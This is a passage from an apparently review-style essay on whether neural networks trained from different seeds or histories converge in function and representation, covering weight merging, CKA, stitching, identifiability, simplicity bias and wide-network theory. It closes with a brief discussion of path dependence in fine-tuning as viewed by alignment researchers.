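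A zero barrier is also weak evidence that two networks compute similar functions, because the average loss can stay low along the path while individual predictions change. Ainsworth and colleagues split CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of image, between two networks. One received 20 per cent of the examples from the first 50 classes and 80 per cent of those from the other 50, and the other received the remainder. After weight matching, a blend of their weights had a lower test loss than either network, though not a higher accuracy. The weights could be merged even though such different training data almost certainly led the networks to favour different classes.

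Merging many networks is harder than merging two. The original method matches each network to the average of all the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may be a bad network. The paper proposes merging the networks in pairs and then merging the results.

### Features that recur and features that don't

Weight matching aligns the neurons of different networks so that the networks can be merged. Li and colleagues had earlier aligned neurons to see whether separately trained image classifiers learn the same features. They first paired neurons one to one, then predicted each neuron's activity from a few neurons in the other network, and then matched groups of neurons. Some features, but not all, appeared reliably in several networks. Groups of neurons in different networks often carried the same information even when the individual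 neurons didn't match.

For example, one network might have a neuron for the brightness of the left half of a picture and another for the right half, while a second network has one neuron for the sum of the two and one for the difference. If the two halves vary independently and by the same amount, no neuron in the second network has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the first. The two pairs of neurons contain the same information, and a rotation turns one pair into the other.

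Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, measured how flexible a mapping must be to align image networks trained from different seeds. They compared the best reordering of neurons, the best rotation and the best linear map of any kind. The linear maps were only slightly better than rotations, so most of the apparent difference between the networks is a change of coordinates. Alignment was strongest in the earliest layers and fell with depth on all three measures.

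Reordering the neurons alone did worse, but still better than chance. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the correlation after the best reordering ranged from 0.79 in the best-matched layer to 0.23 in the worst. When Kapoor and colleagues applied a random rotation to one network before matching, these figures fell to 0.74 and 0.14. The rotation would have made no difference if the neurons mattered only as a group, so individual neurons in these networks have some shared meaning across seeds. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, showed no sign of this.

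More surprisingly, nearly all of the eventual alignment was in place after the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy levelled off. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that it comes largely from the statistics of the images and the design of the networks, rather than from the finished solution to the task. Early layers stayed closely aligned on unfamiliar kinds of image, but deep layers became less aligned as the images became more unfamiliar. This fits D'Amour and colleagues' finding that equally accurate classifiers disagree more on unusual photographs.

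Language models show a similar pattern across layers. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compared 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their random seed, and found that the shallow layers were generally more alike than the deep ones. Attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others, were more alike than the representations.

Lists of features need extra caution because the tool that extracts them can give different results on the same model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a language model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, many of which people can interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that, on multiple layers of three language models, autoencoders that differed only in their random seed found different sets of features. In one case,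 with about 131,000 features for part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. A difference between two language models' feature lists might therefore come from the autoencoders' seeds rather than from the models.

### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, avoids pairing neurons altogether. It measures whether two networks treat the same inputs as similar. Researchers show both networks the same inputs and record the activations in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. They subtract each column's average, then calculate

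CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The top of the fraction grows with every covariance between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other. The bottom scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. The same number comes from listing how similar each network's activations are for every pair of inputs, and taking the cosine between the two lists.

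Reordering the neurons, rotating the representation or multiplying all of it by one number leaves CKA unchanged, so the two pairs of brightness neurons have a CKA of 1. But as Usama and Chang (2026) note in *Convergence Without Understanding*, CKA also responds to changes that do not affect behaviour. Tripling the left-brightness signal in one network lowers its CKA with the original to 0.78, although the next layer could undo the change by dividing by three. A low CKA therefore does not prove that two networks hold different information.

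A high CKA can be just as misleading. Suppose two networks share one strong feature, and each also has a second feature with a tenth of the variance and no relation to the other network's. Their CKA is 0.99, even if every answer depends only on the weak features. Using too few inputs also raises CKA. If two networks have 1,000 neurons each and every neuron produces independent noise, CKA is about 0.5 with 1,000 inputs and 0.09 with 10,000.

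### Stitching networks together

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers connect the early layers of network A to the late layers of network B with a small layer, often a linear map, and train only that layer. If the combined network is accurate, A's early layers must provide the information that B's late layers use, in a form that the small layer can convert.

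Stitching is closer to a test of function than CKA is, because the stitched network has to produce correct answers. Success doesn't show that A uses the information in the same way as B, though, and a connecting layer trained on the task may do some of the computation itself. Failure doesn't prove that the information is missing, since a more flexible connection might have found it. According to Usama and Chang, earlier experiments succeeded with early and middle layers but failed with late ones.

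*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) describes a way to stitch networks without training a connection. The method starts with a set of anchors, which are examples that both networks have processed, and describes each new input by the cosines of the angles between its representation and those of the anchors. Two networks might place a Persian cat at unrelated coordinates, one in 512 dimensions and the other in 2,048, but still put it close to the anchor cats and far from the anchor lorries. Rotating or rescaling a representation changes the coordinates but not these angles. Later layers trained on the angles from one network can then use those from another.

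Success with this method is better evidence of shared geometry than success with a trained connection. The method depends on knowing that the anchors are the same examples in both networks.

### What translation encoders learn

Chang and Rafferty (2020), in *Encodings of Source Syntax*, asked whether a translation network's encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, learns different things about English grammar depending on the target language. They trained five separate networks to translate English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and a sixth that only reproduced the English. All six learned from the same 11 million United Nations sentences.

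Chang and Rafferty then froze the encoders and trained small classifiers, called probes, on their activations. After each word, a probe predicted the type of the phrase containing that word, the next larger phrase, or the one above that. Accuracy differed by less than 2 percentage points across the five foreign languages. It was also high or low for the same types of phrase across encoders, with correlations above 0.98, and for largely the same sentences, with correlations above 0.85. The networks' BLEU scores nevertheless ranged from 24.9 for Chinese to 56.3 for Spanish.

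The network that copied English learned much less grammar, so translation does seem to help networks learn grammar. But the encoders' similarity across languages may be due in large part to their design, since they all read from left to right and process one word at a time. When Chang and Rafferty trained a network of the same design on the phrase labels, with no translation, its accuracy on individual sentences correlated at 0.84 with that of the translation encoders. A parser of a quite different type often did well on sentences where these networks did poorly.

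Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*. They studied one large network that translated between English and 102 other languages. They compared sets of activations by finding the combinations of neurons that correlated most strongly between two sets, then averaging those correlations. When the network translated the same English sentences into different languages, the encoder's representations of those sentences grew further apart from layer to layer.

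Both results can be true, because probes for phrase structure measure only that part of a representation, while Kudugunta and colleagues compared nearly all of it. Encoders could capture the same grammar and still represent a sentence differently depending on whether it will be translated into Turkish or Spanish. The networks of Chang and Rafferty also had no weights in common, whereas the multilingual network used a single set of weights for every target language. Each of its inputs began with a marker for the target language, so the same weights had to process the same sentence differently for each language.

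Neither study compares encoders that differ only in random seed, which would show how much of the variation is due to the target language. Artetxe and colleagues compared only the output of their six final systems, so it is unknown whether those systems also represent German sentences in similar ways.

### Equal accuracy after different histories

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested whether long training on the same data removes the traces of earlier training. Each experiment used a pair of small image networks with identical starting weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence.

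Mutlu measured the difference in representations as 1 minus the average CKA of two layers, so identical representations score 0. After 10,000 shared training steps, the two networks in each of 20 pairs differed in accuracy by an average of 0.25 percentage points and gave different answers for 2.74 per cent of images. Their representations still differed by 0.153. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the difference was 0.190 after 50,000 steps and showed no sign of shrinking.

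The effect also appeared when both networks learned all ten digits from the start, one with upright images first and the other with rotated ones, so it did not depend on learning different digits first. Replacing the standard neurons with "leaky" ones reduced the difference after 50,000 steps from 0.155 to 0.115. A standard neuron outputs zero for any negative input and can get stuck there, while a leaky one lets a small signal through. Five pairs are too few to be sure of the reduction, but it suggests that some traces of the early training survive because neurons stop learning.

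The different representations were about equally useful. When Mutlu trained new output layers on the frozen networks with 500 examples of each digit, accuracy differed by only 0.09 points on average.

Behaviour converged less than the study's title suggests. The two groups of networks made mistakes on about 1.4 and 1.5 per cent of images, so networks with no mistakes in common would disagree on 2.9 per cent, and the measured disagreement was almost as high, at 2.74 per cent. If Mutlu measured both on the same test images, chance-corrected agreement is only about 0.05, compared with 0.62 for the ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. These pairs had similar accuracy but got mostly different images wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence that networks can be equally accurate without having the same representations, but it doesn't settle whether networks that compute the same function must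 have the same representations.

Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, found the reverse: networks with a shared geometry still behaved in individually recognisable ways. With enough training, a classifier can reach neural collapse, where its last hidden layer gives nearly the same activations for every image in a class and the classes are evenly spaced. They trained five digit classifiers until this happened, then rotated each network's output layer into the coordinates of each of the others. In all 20 combinations, they could identify which network the output layer came from by the pattern of scores it produced in the other network's coordinates.

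### One function, many representations

A linear network is simple enough to settle the question exactly. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks that multiply an input x by one table of weights and then another:

output = W₂W₁x

The hidden representation is W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the representation but leaves the output the same for every input, because the two changes cancel out. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange the hidden representations of a set of items into the shape of an elephant without changing the network's answers.

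Networks can solve the same task with different hidden representations, but among the solutions with the smallest total squared weights, these representations differ only by rotations and reflections. The similarity between the hidden representations of any two inputs is therefore the same in every such network, and depends only on the training data.

Networks that compute the same function can differ in ways that might matter in practice. For example, a network that copies two independent signals of equal strength could pass both on unchanged, or it could triple the second signal in the hidden layer and divide it by three afterwards. The outputs are identical, but the CKA between the hidden layers is 0.78. The total squared weights are 4 in the first network and 11.1 in the second. Small random changes to the weights cause errors in proportion to these totals, so the second network is almost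 three times as sensitive to such changes.

Braun and colleagues proved more generally that a network must use a representation that reflects the task if it is to resist noise in its weights, but not if it only has to resist noise in its inputs or perform well on new data. They found the same principles in simulations of nonlinear networks. When separately trained networks have similar representations, the reason may therefore be that these representations are robust or economical, rather than that the task requires them.

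Some classifiers and language models score each answer by taking the dot product of a vector for the input and a vector for the answer. Under certain conditions, identifiability theorems guarantee that two such models with exactly equal probabilities have the same representations up to a linear map. But real networks rarely compute exactly the same function, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee that the representations match even approximately up to a linear map.

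They constructed pairs of models that arrange the answers differently in space, then made the answer vectors longer, which makes both models more confident:

| Length of answer vectors | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Similarity of representations (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The divergence is close to zero because it gives little weight to unlikely answers. Suppose two models are both almost certain that a picture shows a cat. One gives "dog" a probability of 1 in 10,000 and "ship" 1 in a million, and the other swaps these two probabilities. The divergence between them is less than 0.001 bits, but the first model places the picture nearer to dogs than to ships, and the second does the reverse.

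Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one classifier, and between cars and horses in the other. The classifiers had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the divergence between them was about 1.1, so this is another case of equal performance without nearly equal functions.

They also defined a stricter distance between models that takes the logarithms of small probabilities into account, and proved that models close by this measure must have similar representations. On artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other on average and had more similar representations. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were too far apart for the guarantee to apply.

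### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Many different representations could support the same behaviour, so any convergence needs an explanation. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that capable networks are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's view that what we see is a shadow of an ideal world.

Huh and colleagues found that vision models and language models agree more about which items are similar as the models get larger. They tested this on pictures with matching captions. For each picture, they found the handful of other pictures that the vision model places closest, then counted how many of their captions the language model also places closest to the original caption. With 1,000 pairs and ten neighbours each, unrelated models would agree on about 1 per cent of neighbours.

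Shared training text cannot easily explain this, because one model learns from pixels and the other from words. What the two have in common is the world that the pictures show and the words describe. Huh and colleagues make the idea precise with a measure of how often two events occur together:

log (P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)))

If two events each occur in 1 per cent of scenes and occur together in 0.5 per cent, they occur together 50 times as often as they would if they were independent. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 3.9. This number could be estimated from either photographs or written descriptions of enough scenes. A model whose representations reproduce it for every pair of events would have the same geometry whether it learned from photographs or text.

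*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) summarises three reasons why training might lead different models to similar representations. Gradient descent may favour simple representations. Larger models can express more functions, so different designs are more likely to have a good solution in common. And the more tasks a model has to perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them.

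The hypothesis also has practical support. In 2025, Jha and colleagues translated between the embedding spaces of different models without paired examples. Maiorca describes methods that connect models of text and images, and reports that brain scans of different people viewing the same material can be aligned in a similar way. Unsupervised machine translation has long relied on a similar regularity. VecMap, for example, can align German and English word embeddings only if related words have similar neighbours in both languages. However, Marchisio and colleagues found failures with mismatched French and English text, so the shared geometry seems to depend on the two collections describing similar things.

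Cifuentes offers some theoretical support by studying abstract machines that track a hidden state and use it to predict their observations. For two classes of these machines, the smallest ones that make nearly the same predictions must have nearly the same internal structure. This fails for unrestricted machines. As with the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, similar behaviour leads to similar structure only when something also limits the machine's complexity.

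### What the convergence consists of

The first objection is that similarity measurements can make larger models appear more similar even when they are not, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Wider layers raise scores such as CKA, as in the example with random noise. Deeper models also offer more chances for a lucky match, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best result. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers give 2,304.

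To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the inputs of one model, so that a picture of a cat might be paired with a caption about a bridge, and recalculated the scores to find out how high they could get by chance. They counted only similarity above that level. When a result was the highest score from many layer comparisons, they also took the highest score from each shuffle.

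After the correction, the trend towards greater similarity in CKA and other measures of overall geometry largely disappeared. Agreement remained about which items are closest neighbours, but not about the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on which items are close neighbours.

Later papers dispute what this contrast means. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the surviving measures cover small neighbourhoods instead of the whole space, and compare relationships instead of distances. Either difference might explain why they survive. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction for choosing the best layer can itself remove the trend in CKA, and concludes that convergence of the overall geometry remains an open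 question.

Even if the trend is real, it is unclear what the models are converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports no consensus on this, and says that the link between better performance and greater similarity holds only for the nearest-neighbour measure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but rejects the Platonic interpretation. It argues that events in the world are not themselves a representation, so representations cannot converge to them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence fits the much weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

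### Similar representations and different answers

Usama and Chang asked whether similar representations lead to similar reasoning. They gave 16 language models from eight families 800 problems on mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. For their main results, they compared 14 of them in pairs, using the activations at the last word of each problem.

Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and only 0.274 after it. They take this to mean that the models encode problems in similar ways but produce answers differently. Some of the drop may simply be due to the models' different vocabularies, since the last layers prepare a choice among the model's own tokens.

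Usama and Chang found that, overall, models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (CKA 0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830). This is the opposite of what would be expected if models converge because they understand the world better. The result varied by subject. CKA was higher on hard problems by 0.110 in science and 0.084 for common misconceptions, but the difference in common sense was a negligible 0.007. In mathematics, CKA was 0.122 higher on easy problems. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike, but they say this explanation still needs a separate test.

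Randomly initialised, untrained models had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained models in the same comparison. Much of the similarity between language models may therefore come from their design and inputs. Kapoor and colleagues drew the same conclusion about image networks from their early alignment. Shuffling the inputs would not reveal this, because two untrained networks can both give similar activations to similar sentences, and shuffling destroys that relationship as well as any learned one. A comparison with untrained networks is needed to show how much of the similarity is learned.

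Finally, Usama and Chang tested whether models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict from one model's activations whether its answers were correct also did so for another model, with 66 per cent accuracy. When they removed from the models' activations the directions that the probe relied on, only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of answers changed. They conclude that the models share information about correctness without using it. However, the evidence that the models share much of this information is thin, because always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 per cent of the time.

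## Why training might pick one function among many

Large networks have enough weights to fit their training data with many different functions. When separate runs still learn similar functions, something must have narrowed the choice. A model with two weights is small enough to show what can narrow it.

### Data, penalty and start

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with input (1, 1) and answer 2. This is the earlier problem of fitting a line to one point, in a slightly more general form. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the example, and gradient descent ends at

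w = w₀ + x (y − w₀·x) / ‖x‖²

where w₀ is the starting pair of weights, x is the input, y is the answer and w₀·x is the model's initial prediction. This is the smallest change to the starting weights that fits the example.

A training run that starts with weights (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), while one that starts at (2, 0) stays there. The two resulting models agree on every input whose two numbers are equal, but on the input (1, −1) the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 2.

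A second example removes the difference only if it is informative. The input (2, 2) with the answer 4, for example, adds nothing.

A small penalty on large weights also removes the difference between runs. If the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + 0.01(w₁² + w₂²), its only minimum is at about (0.995, 0.995), and every run eventually predicts 0 at (1, −1). With a step size of 0.1, the error on the training example shrinks by about 40 per cent per step, but the difference between the two weights shrinks by only 0.2 per cent per step and takes about 350 steps to halve. Simon and colleagues describe the same two stages for neural networks with a very small penalty and unlimited training time, where training first minimises the loss and then shrinks the weights without raising it. A run that stops as soon as its loss levels off may therefore keep most of the influence of its starting weights.

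In this model, the data determine the sum of the weights. The difference between the weights depends on the penalty if training includes one and runs long enough, and otherwise on their initial values. Neural networks are more complicated, because their loss can have several minima even with a penalty.

Gradient descent can also favour some solutions without a penalty. Runs that start at or near (0, 0) all end near (1, 1), which has the smallest sum of squared weights of any solution. Researchers call this kind of preference implicit bias, and *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes a widespread belief that it is a key reason why networks do well on new data. If every run has the same strong implicit bias, their functions will also be more alike.

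### Very wide networks

A very wide neural network trains almost as if its output were a linear function of its weights. Lee, Xiao and colleagues proved this in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) for networks with a common scale of initial weights and a small enough step size. When each layer has many neurons, tiny changes to all the weights can add up to a large change in the output. Because each weight moves so little, the output changes almost in proportion to the changes in the weights. The squared loss is then convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

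The neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′), measures how strongly a training step on input x′ changes the output for input x. In the two-weight model it is the dot product of the two inputs. For (1, 1) and (1, −1) this is 0, which is why training on one had no effect on the other. In an infinitely wide network of the kind Lee and colleagues studied, the kernel is the same for every random start and does not change during training. After training on one example, x₁ with the answer y₁, the network's prediction is

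f(x) = f₀(x) + (Θ(x, x₁) / Θ(x₁, x₁)) × (y₁ − f₀(x₁))

where f₀ is the function that the untrained network computes. With more examples, tables of kernel values replace the single numbers.

Only f₀, the network's function before training, differs between runs. Training cancels its effect at the training examples and reduces it at similar inputs, but can leave it intact elsewhere. Infinitely wide networks therefore still disagree on new inputs, even though their training problem is convex. Across seeds, their predictions for any one input follow a bell curve, and Lee and colleagues found that the theory accurately described the spread among networks of finite width.

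According to the formula, this spread depends on the training inputs but not on their answers. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a practical consequence for a network trained to imitate another, untrained network on the training inputs. In the infinite-width limit, the trained network's average squared error on a new input is proportional to the variance between separately trained networks. Researchers could use this to estimate how much runs would disagree without training many of them.

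In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) trained groups of 20 networks to sort photographs of clothing into two categories. They subtracted each network's untrained output from its later output to remove the initial function. The remaining variance between networks was inversely proportional to their width, so networks four times as wide would typically differ half as much.

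This theory describes "lazy" training, in which the hidden features hardly change, but real networks usually learn features. Starting with smaller weights in the last layer forces the other weights to move further, so the features change even at infinite width. In this "rich" limit, the initial function is zero for every input and therefore no longer makes the runs differ. Geiger and colleagues found the same relationship between variance and width in both lazy and rich training.

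Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested the rich regime on larger tasks. They looked for the width at which making a network wider hardly changed its loss during training:

| Task | Training | Approximate width needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, five million tiny images | One pass | 128 |
| ImageNet photographs | Four passes, with altered copies | 512 |
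| Wikitext-103, text from Wikipedia | One pass | 4,000 |

The networks' scores for the correct answers on individual test inputs also converged as width increased. Convergence required wider networks when tasks were harder or training was longer. Averaging several narrow networks removed the variation between seeds but did not match the performance of one wide network, so narrow networks also share errors.

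Wide-network theory may explain why the larger Pythia models became more alike across seeds. In the rich limit, the neurons in a layer behave like independent draws from a distribution that does not depend on the seed, so the more neurons there are, the more likely each is to have a close counterpart in another run. This may also explain why Ainsworth and colleagues could merge very wide networks but not ordinary ones. The Pythia models differ in depth as well as width, however, so they do not isolate the effect of width.

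Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy approximations to infinitely large ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. If the hypothesis is right and training is in the rich regime, much of the disagreement between networks trained from different seeds should disappear as the networks grow.

### Simplicity bias

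Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others. The simplicity-bias argument is that simple functions correspond to the most. If so, weights chosen at random from all those that fit the training data would usually compute a simple function, and gradient descent would not need a separate bias toward simplicity to find one.

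Suppose one function takes up a thousandth of the space of possible weights, and 100 others that also fit the data take up a millionth each. A random choice among the weights that fit would produce the first function 91 per cent of the time. Two independent choices would both produce it 83 per cent of the time.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) made an early version of this argument. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested it by training a network with two hidden layers to tell even from odd handwritten digits, and repeating the training a million times. They recorded the labels each run gave to 100 test images and treated each different list of labels as a function. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible lists, but a few tens accounted for 90 per cent of the runs.

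Mingard and colleagues then used an approximation for very wide networks to estimate how often randomly chosen weights that fit the training data would produce each list. The same lists were the most common under both methods, and their probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten.

This does not mean that most runs compute the same function for all digits. The runs averaged 1.9 mistakes on the 100 images, so most images must have been easy for nearly every run. Five doubtful images, each labelled independently, can produce 32 different lists. A test set of 10,000 images with the same share of doubtful ones would have 500 doubtful images and about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ possible lists. Mingard and colleagues found that mistakes on different images were roughly independent, as Jordan later found for CIFAR-10. The close match between gradient descent and random sampling is better evidence for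 simplicity bias than the small number of lists.

The experiment also revealed a weakness in the theory of lazy training. Lists that made up about a third of the gradient-descent runs never appeared in 10 million samples from that theory. Mingard and colleagues suspect this may be because the theory assumes infinitely small training steps.

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) sampled random weights directly until a network classified every training example correctly, and reported test accuracy comparable to that of gradient descent. This guess-and-check method is practical only for very small training sets, because random guessing would label 16 two-class examples correctly only once in 65,536 attempts on average.

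Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the comparison put gradient descent at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues had started it from unusually large weights. Such networks give extreme outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as they classify the training examples correctly, and learning almost stops. Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks with each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7:

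| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent from the large weights | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent from better-scaled weights | up to 96.3% |

Gradient descent therefore adds a considerable bias of its own, at least on this task, which should also make its runs more alike. Two networks can disagree on an image only if at least one of them is wrong, so networks that average 96.3 per cent accuracy disagree on at most 7.4 per cent of the images on average. For the guess-and-check networks, the limit is 34.4 per cent.

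Peleg and Hein also found that greater width helped gradient descent but made little difference to guess and check. Greater depth made both worse.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that guess and check can fail completely. They studied networks that reconstruct a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements. The true table has low rank, meaning all its rows are combinations of a few. For several kinds of network, as width grows, random weights that fit the measurements become no better at predicting the rest of the table than random weights chosen without using them. But for linear networks with suitably scaled weights, guess and check becomes more accurate as depth grows, and is perfect in the limit. In their experiments, gradient descent did well in both cases.

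Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for networks built from standard neurons. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data, and we choose random weights that fit n examples in a larger network of width W and depth D. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the larger network is noticeably wrong is at most about

w × d × W × D / n

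if we leave out constants and logarithms. The reason is that the large network can reproduce the small one in an enormous number of ways. If the small network has width 10 and depth 3, and the large one has width 1,000 and depth 10, the top of the fraction is 300,000, although the large network has about 10 million weights.

If two networks are both nearly right on almost all inputs, they must be close to each other on almost all inputs, so this is also a convergence result. It does not contradict the proof by Alexander and colleagues, because that proof keeps the number of measurements fixed as the width grows. In that case, the bound from Madhow and Wang becomes useless.

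Simplicity bias is a natural explanation for Konda's elliptic-curve networks, because a short formula solves that task well. It explains less about the BERT models of McCoy and colleagues, some of which relied on shared words and others on sentence structure. If one of these rules had taken up far more of the weight space than the other, we would expect nearly every run to have learned it.

### Identifiability theorems

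Sometimes there is only one best function. With cross-entropy as the loss and unlimited training data, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Any loss above that minimum equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's.

In the earlier example with "begin" and "start", the lowest possible loss is 0.693, and both networks were only 0.02 above it. Networks that get close enough to the lowest possible loss must therefore assign similar probabilities on ordinary inputs, even if they output different words.

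Identifiability theorems extend this argument to the representations of models that score answers by dot products. If f(x) is the input's vector and g(y) is the answer's, then for any reference answer y₀,

log (P(y | x) / P(y₀ | x)) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

If two models always assign the same probabilities, the right-hand side must be the same for both. Each answer other than y₀ gives one linear equation. When the vectors have M entries, M independent equations are enough to calculate one model's f(x) from the other's, using the same linear map for every input. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proved a theorem of this kind under a "diversity condition", which guarantees enough independent equations.

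With M = 1, for example, one model might have f(x) = 3 and a difference of 2 between its answer vectors, while the other has f(x) = 6 and a difference of 1. Both give a log ratio of 6, and the second model's representation is twice the first's for every input.

The condition requires at least M + 1 possible answers. A language model with vectors of 4,096 entries and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has more than enough. A ten-class image classifier can meet the condition only if its vectors have nine entries or fewer, and most such classifiers use vectors with many more.

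*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves that when a model's output representations are identifiable, its intermediate ones are nearly determined too, up to a rigid transformation such as a rotation. This agrees with Kapoor and colleagues' finding that rotations align image networks almost as well as any linear map does.

Under stronger assumptions, individual neurons can match across networks. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) shows that, under suitable conditions, each neuron recovers one of the hidden variables that generated the data. Neurons with a clear, single meaning should then have counterparts in other networks. The paper tested this with four image networks, and in all twelve comparisons, neurons with clearer meanings were more likely to have a counterpart. The pattern also appeared in recordings from macaque visual cortex and, more weakly,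 in three small language models. The paper cautions that real networks are far from its idealised assumptions.

These theorems do not show that training reaches the best function, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that the match can fail when two models' probabilities are only nearly equal. The theorems also cover only the kinds of input that occur in the training data, so they are compatible with the results of D'Amour and colleagues, whose equally accurate classifiers disagreed much more on unusual photographs.

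### Path dependence in alignment research

Some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, ask how much a model's behaviour depends on chance details of its training. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, calls a training process path independent if it reaches roughly the same outcome whatever the initial weights and the order of the data, and path dependent otherwise.

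If training is path independent, researchers who study one run learn about all the others, and may be able to predict a model's behaviour from the training process alone. If it is path dependent, models with the same test scores may have different dispositions, like the two-weight models that agree everywhere except on inputs such as (1, −1). Researchers would then have to examine each model separately, perhaps by studying its internal mechanisms. However, variety between runs could help developers who want to reject models with dangerous mechanisms, because some of the models might pass.

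The post argues that fine-tuning becomes less path dependent the closer pretraining comes to convergence, the point where more training brings little improvement. Its main evidence is whether researchers can blend the weights of two fine-tuned models without raising the loss:

- Fine-tuned copies of BERT often have a loss barrier between them.
- Copies of RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer pretraining, do not.
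- Later pretraining checkpoints of RoBERTa are more likely to lead to copies without a barrier, though that experiment trained only one pair of models for each comparison.

The post also cites OpenAI's work on summarising text. The developers trained each reward model, which scores summaries, with 3 to 10 seeds and kept the best model. This improved performance, so the choice of seed seems to have mattered.

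One possible explanation is that long pretraining makes one set of features stand out as the most useful, so every fine-tuning run adopts it. The largest language models of the time had seen their training text only once and were probably far from convergence. The post therefore predicts that fine-tuning them would be path dependent, and that smaller models trained on more data would give more consistent results. It presents these claims as speculative but testable by experiment.

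The argument depends on a link between mergeable weights and similar behaviour, which the post supports with two studies, one on image networks and one on BERT. But the CIFAR-100 experiment by Ainsworth and colleagues suggests that mergeable weights do not guarantee similar functions. The evidence from reward models is also weaker than it looks if the developers chose and evaluated the seeds on the same examples, because Jordan's results show that most of a winning seed's advantage can be luck.

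Other evidence is consistent with the idea that pretraining reduces path dependence. On unusual photographs, the pretrained BiT networks of D'Amour and colleagues agreed with one another more than the ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch did, even after correcting for chance agreement. The BiT networks were also larger and more accurate, so pretraining may not be the cause. A better test would be to fine-tune many copies of one model from early and late checkpoints, then compare their answers on unfamiliar inputs.

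Whether training counts as path independent can also depend on what researchers measure. Among the Pythia models that trained normally, average accuracy hardly depended on the seed, but individual answers often did. Researchers could therefore call that training path independent if they want to predict a model's test score, but not if they want to predict its response to a particular request.

### Results that remain unexplained

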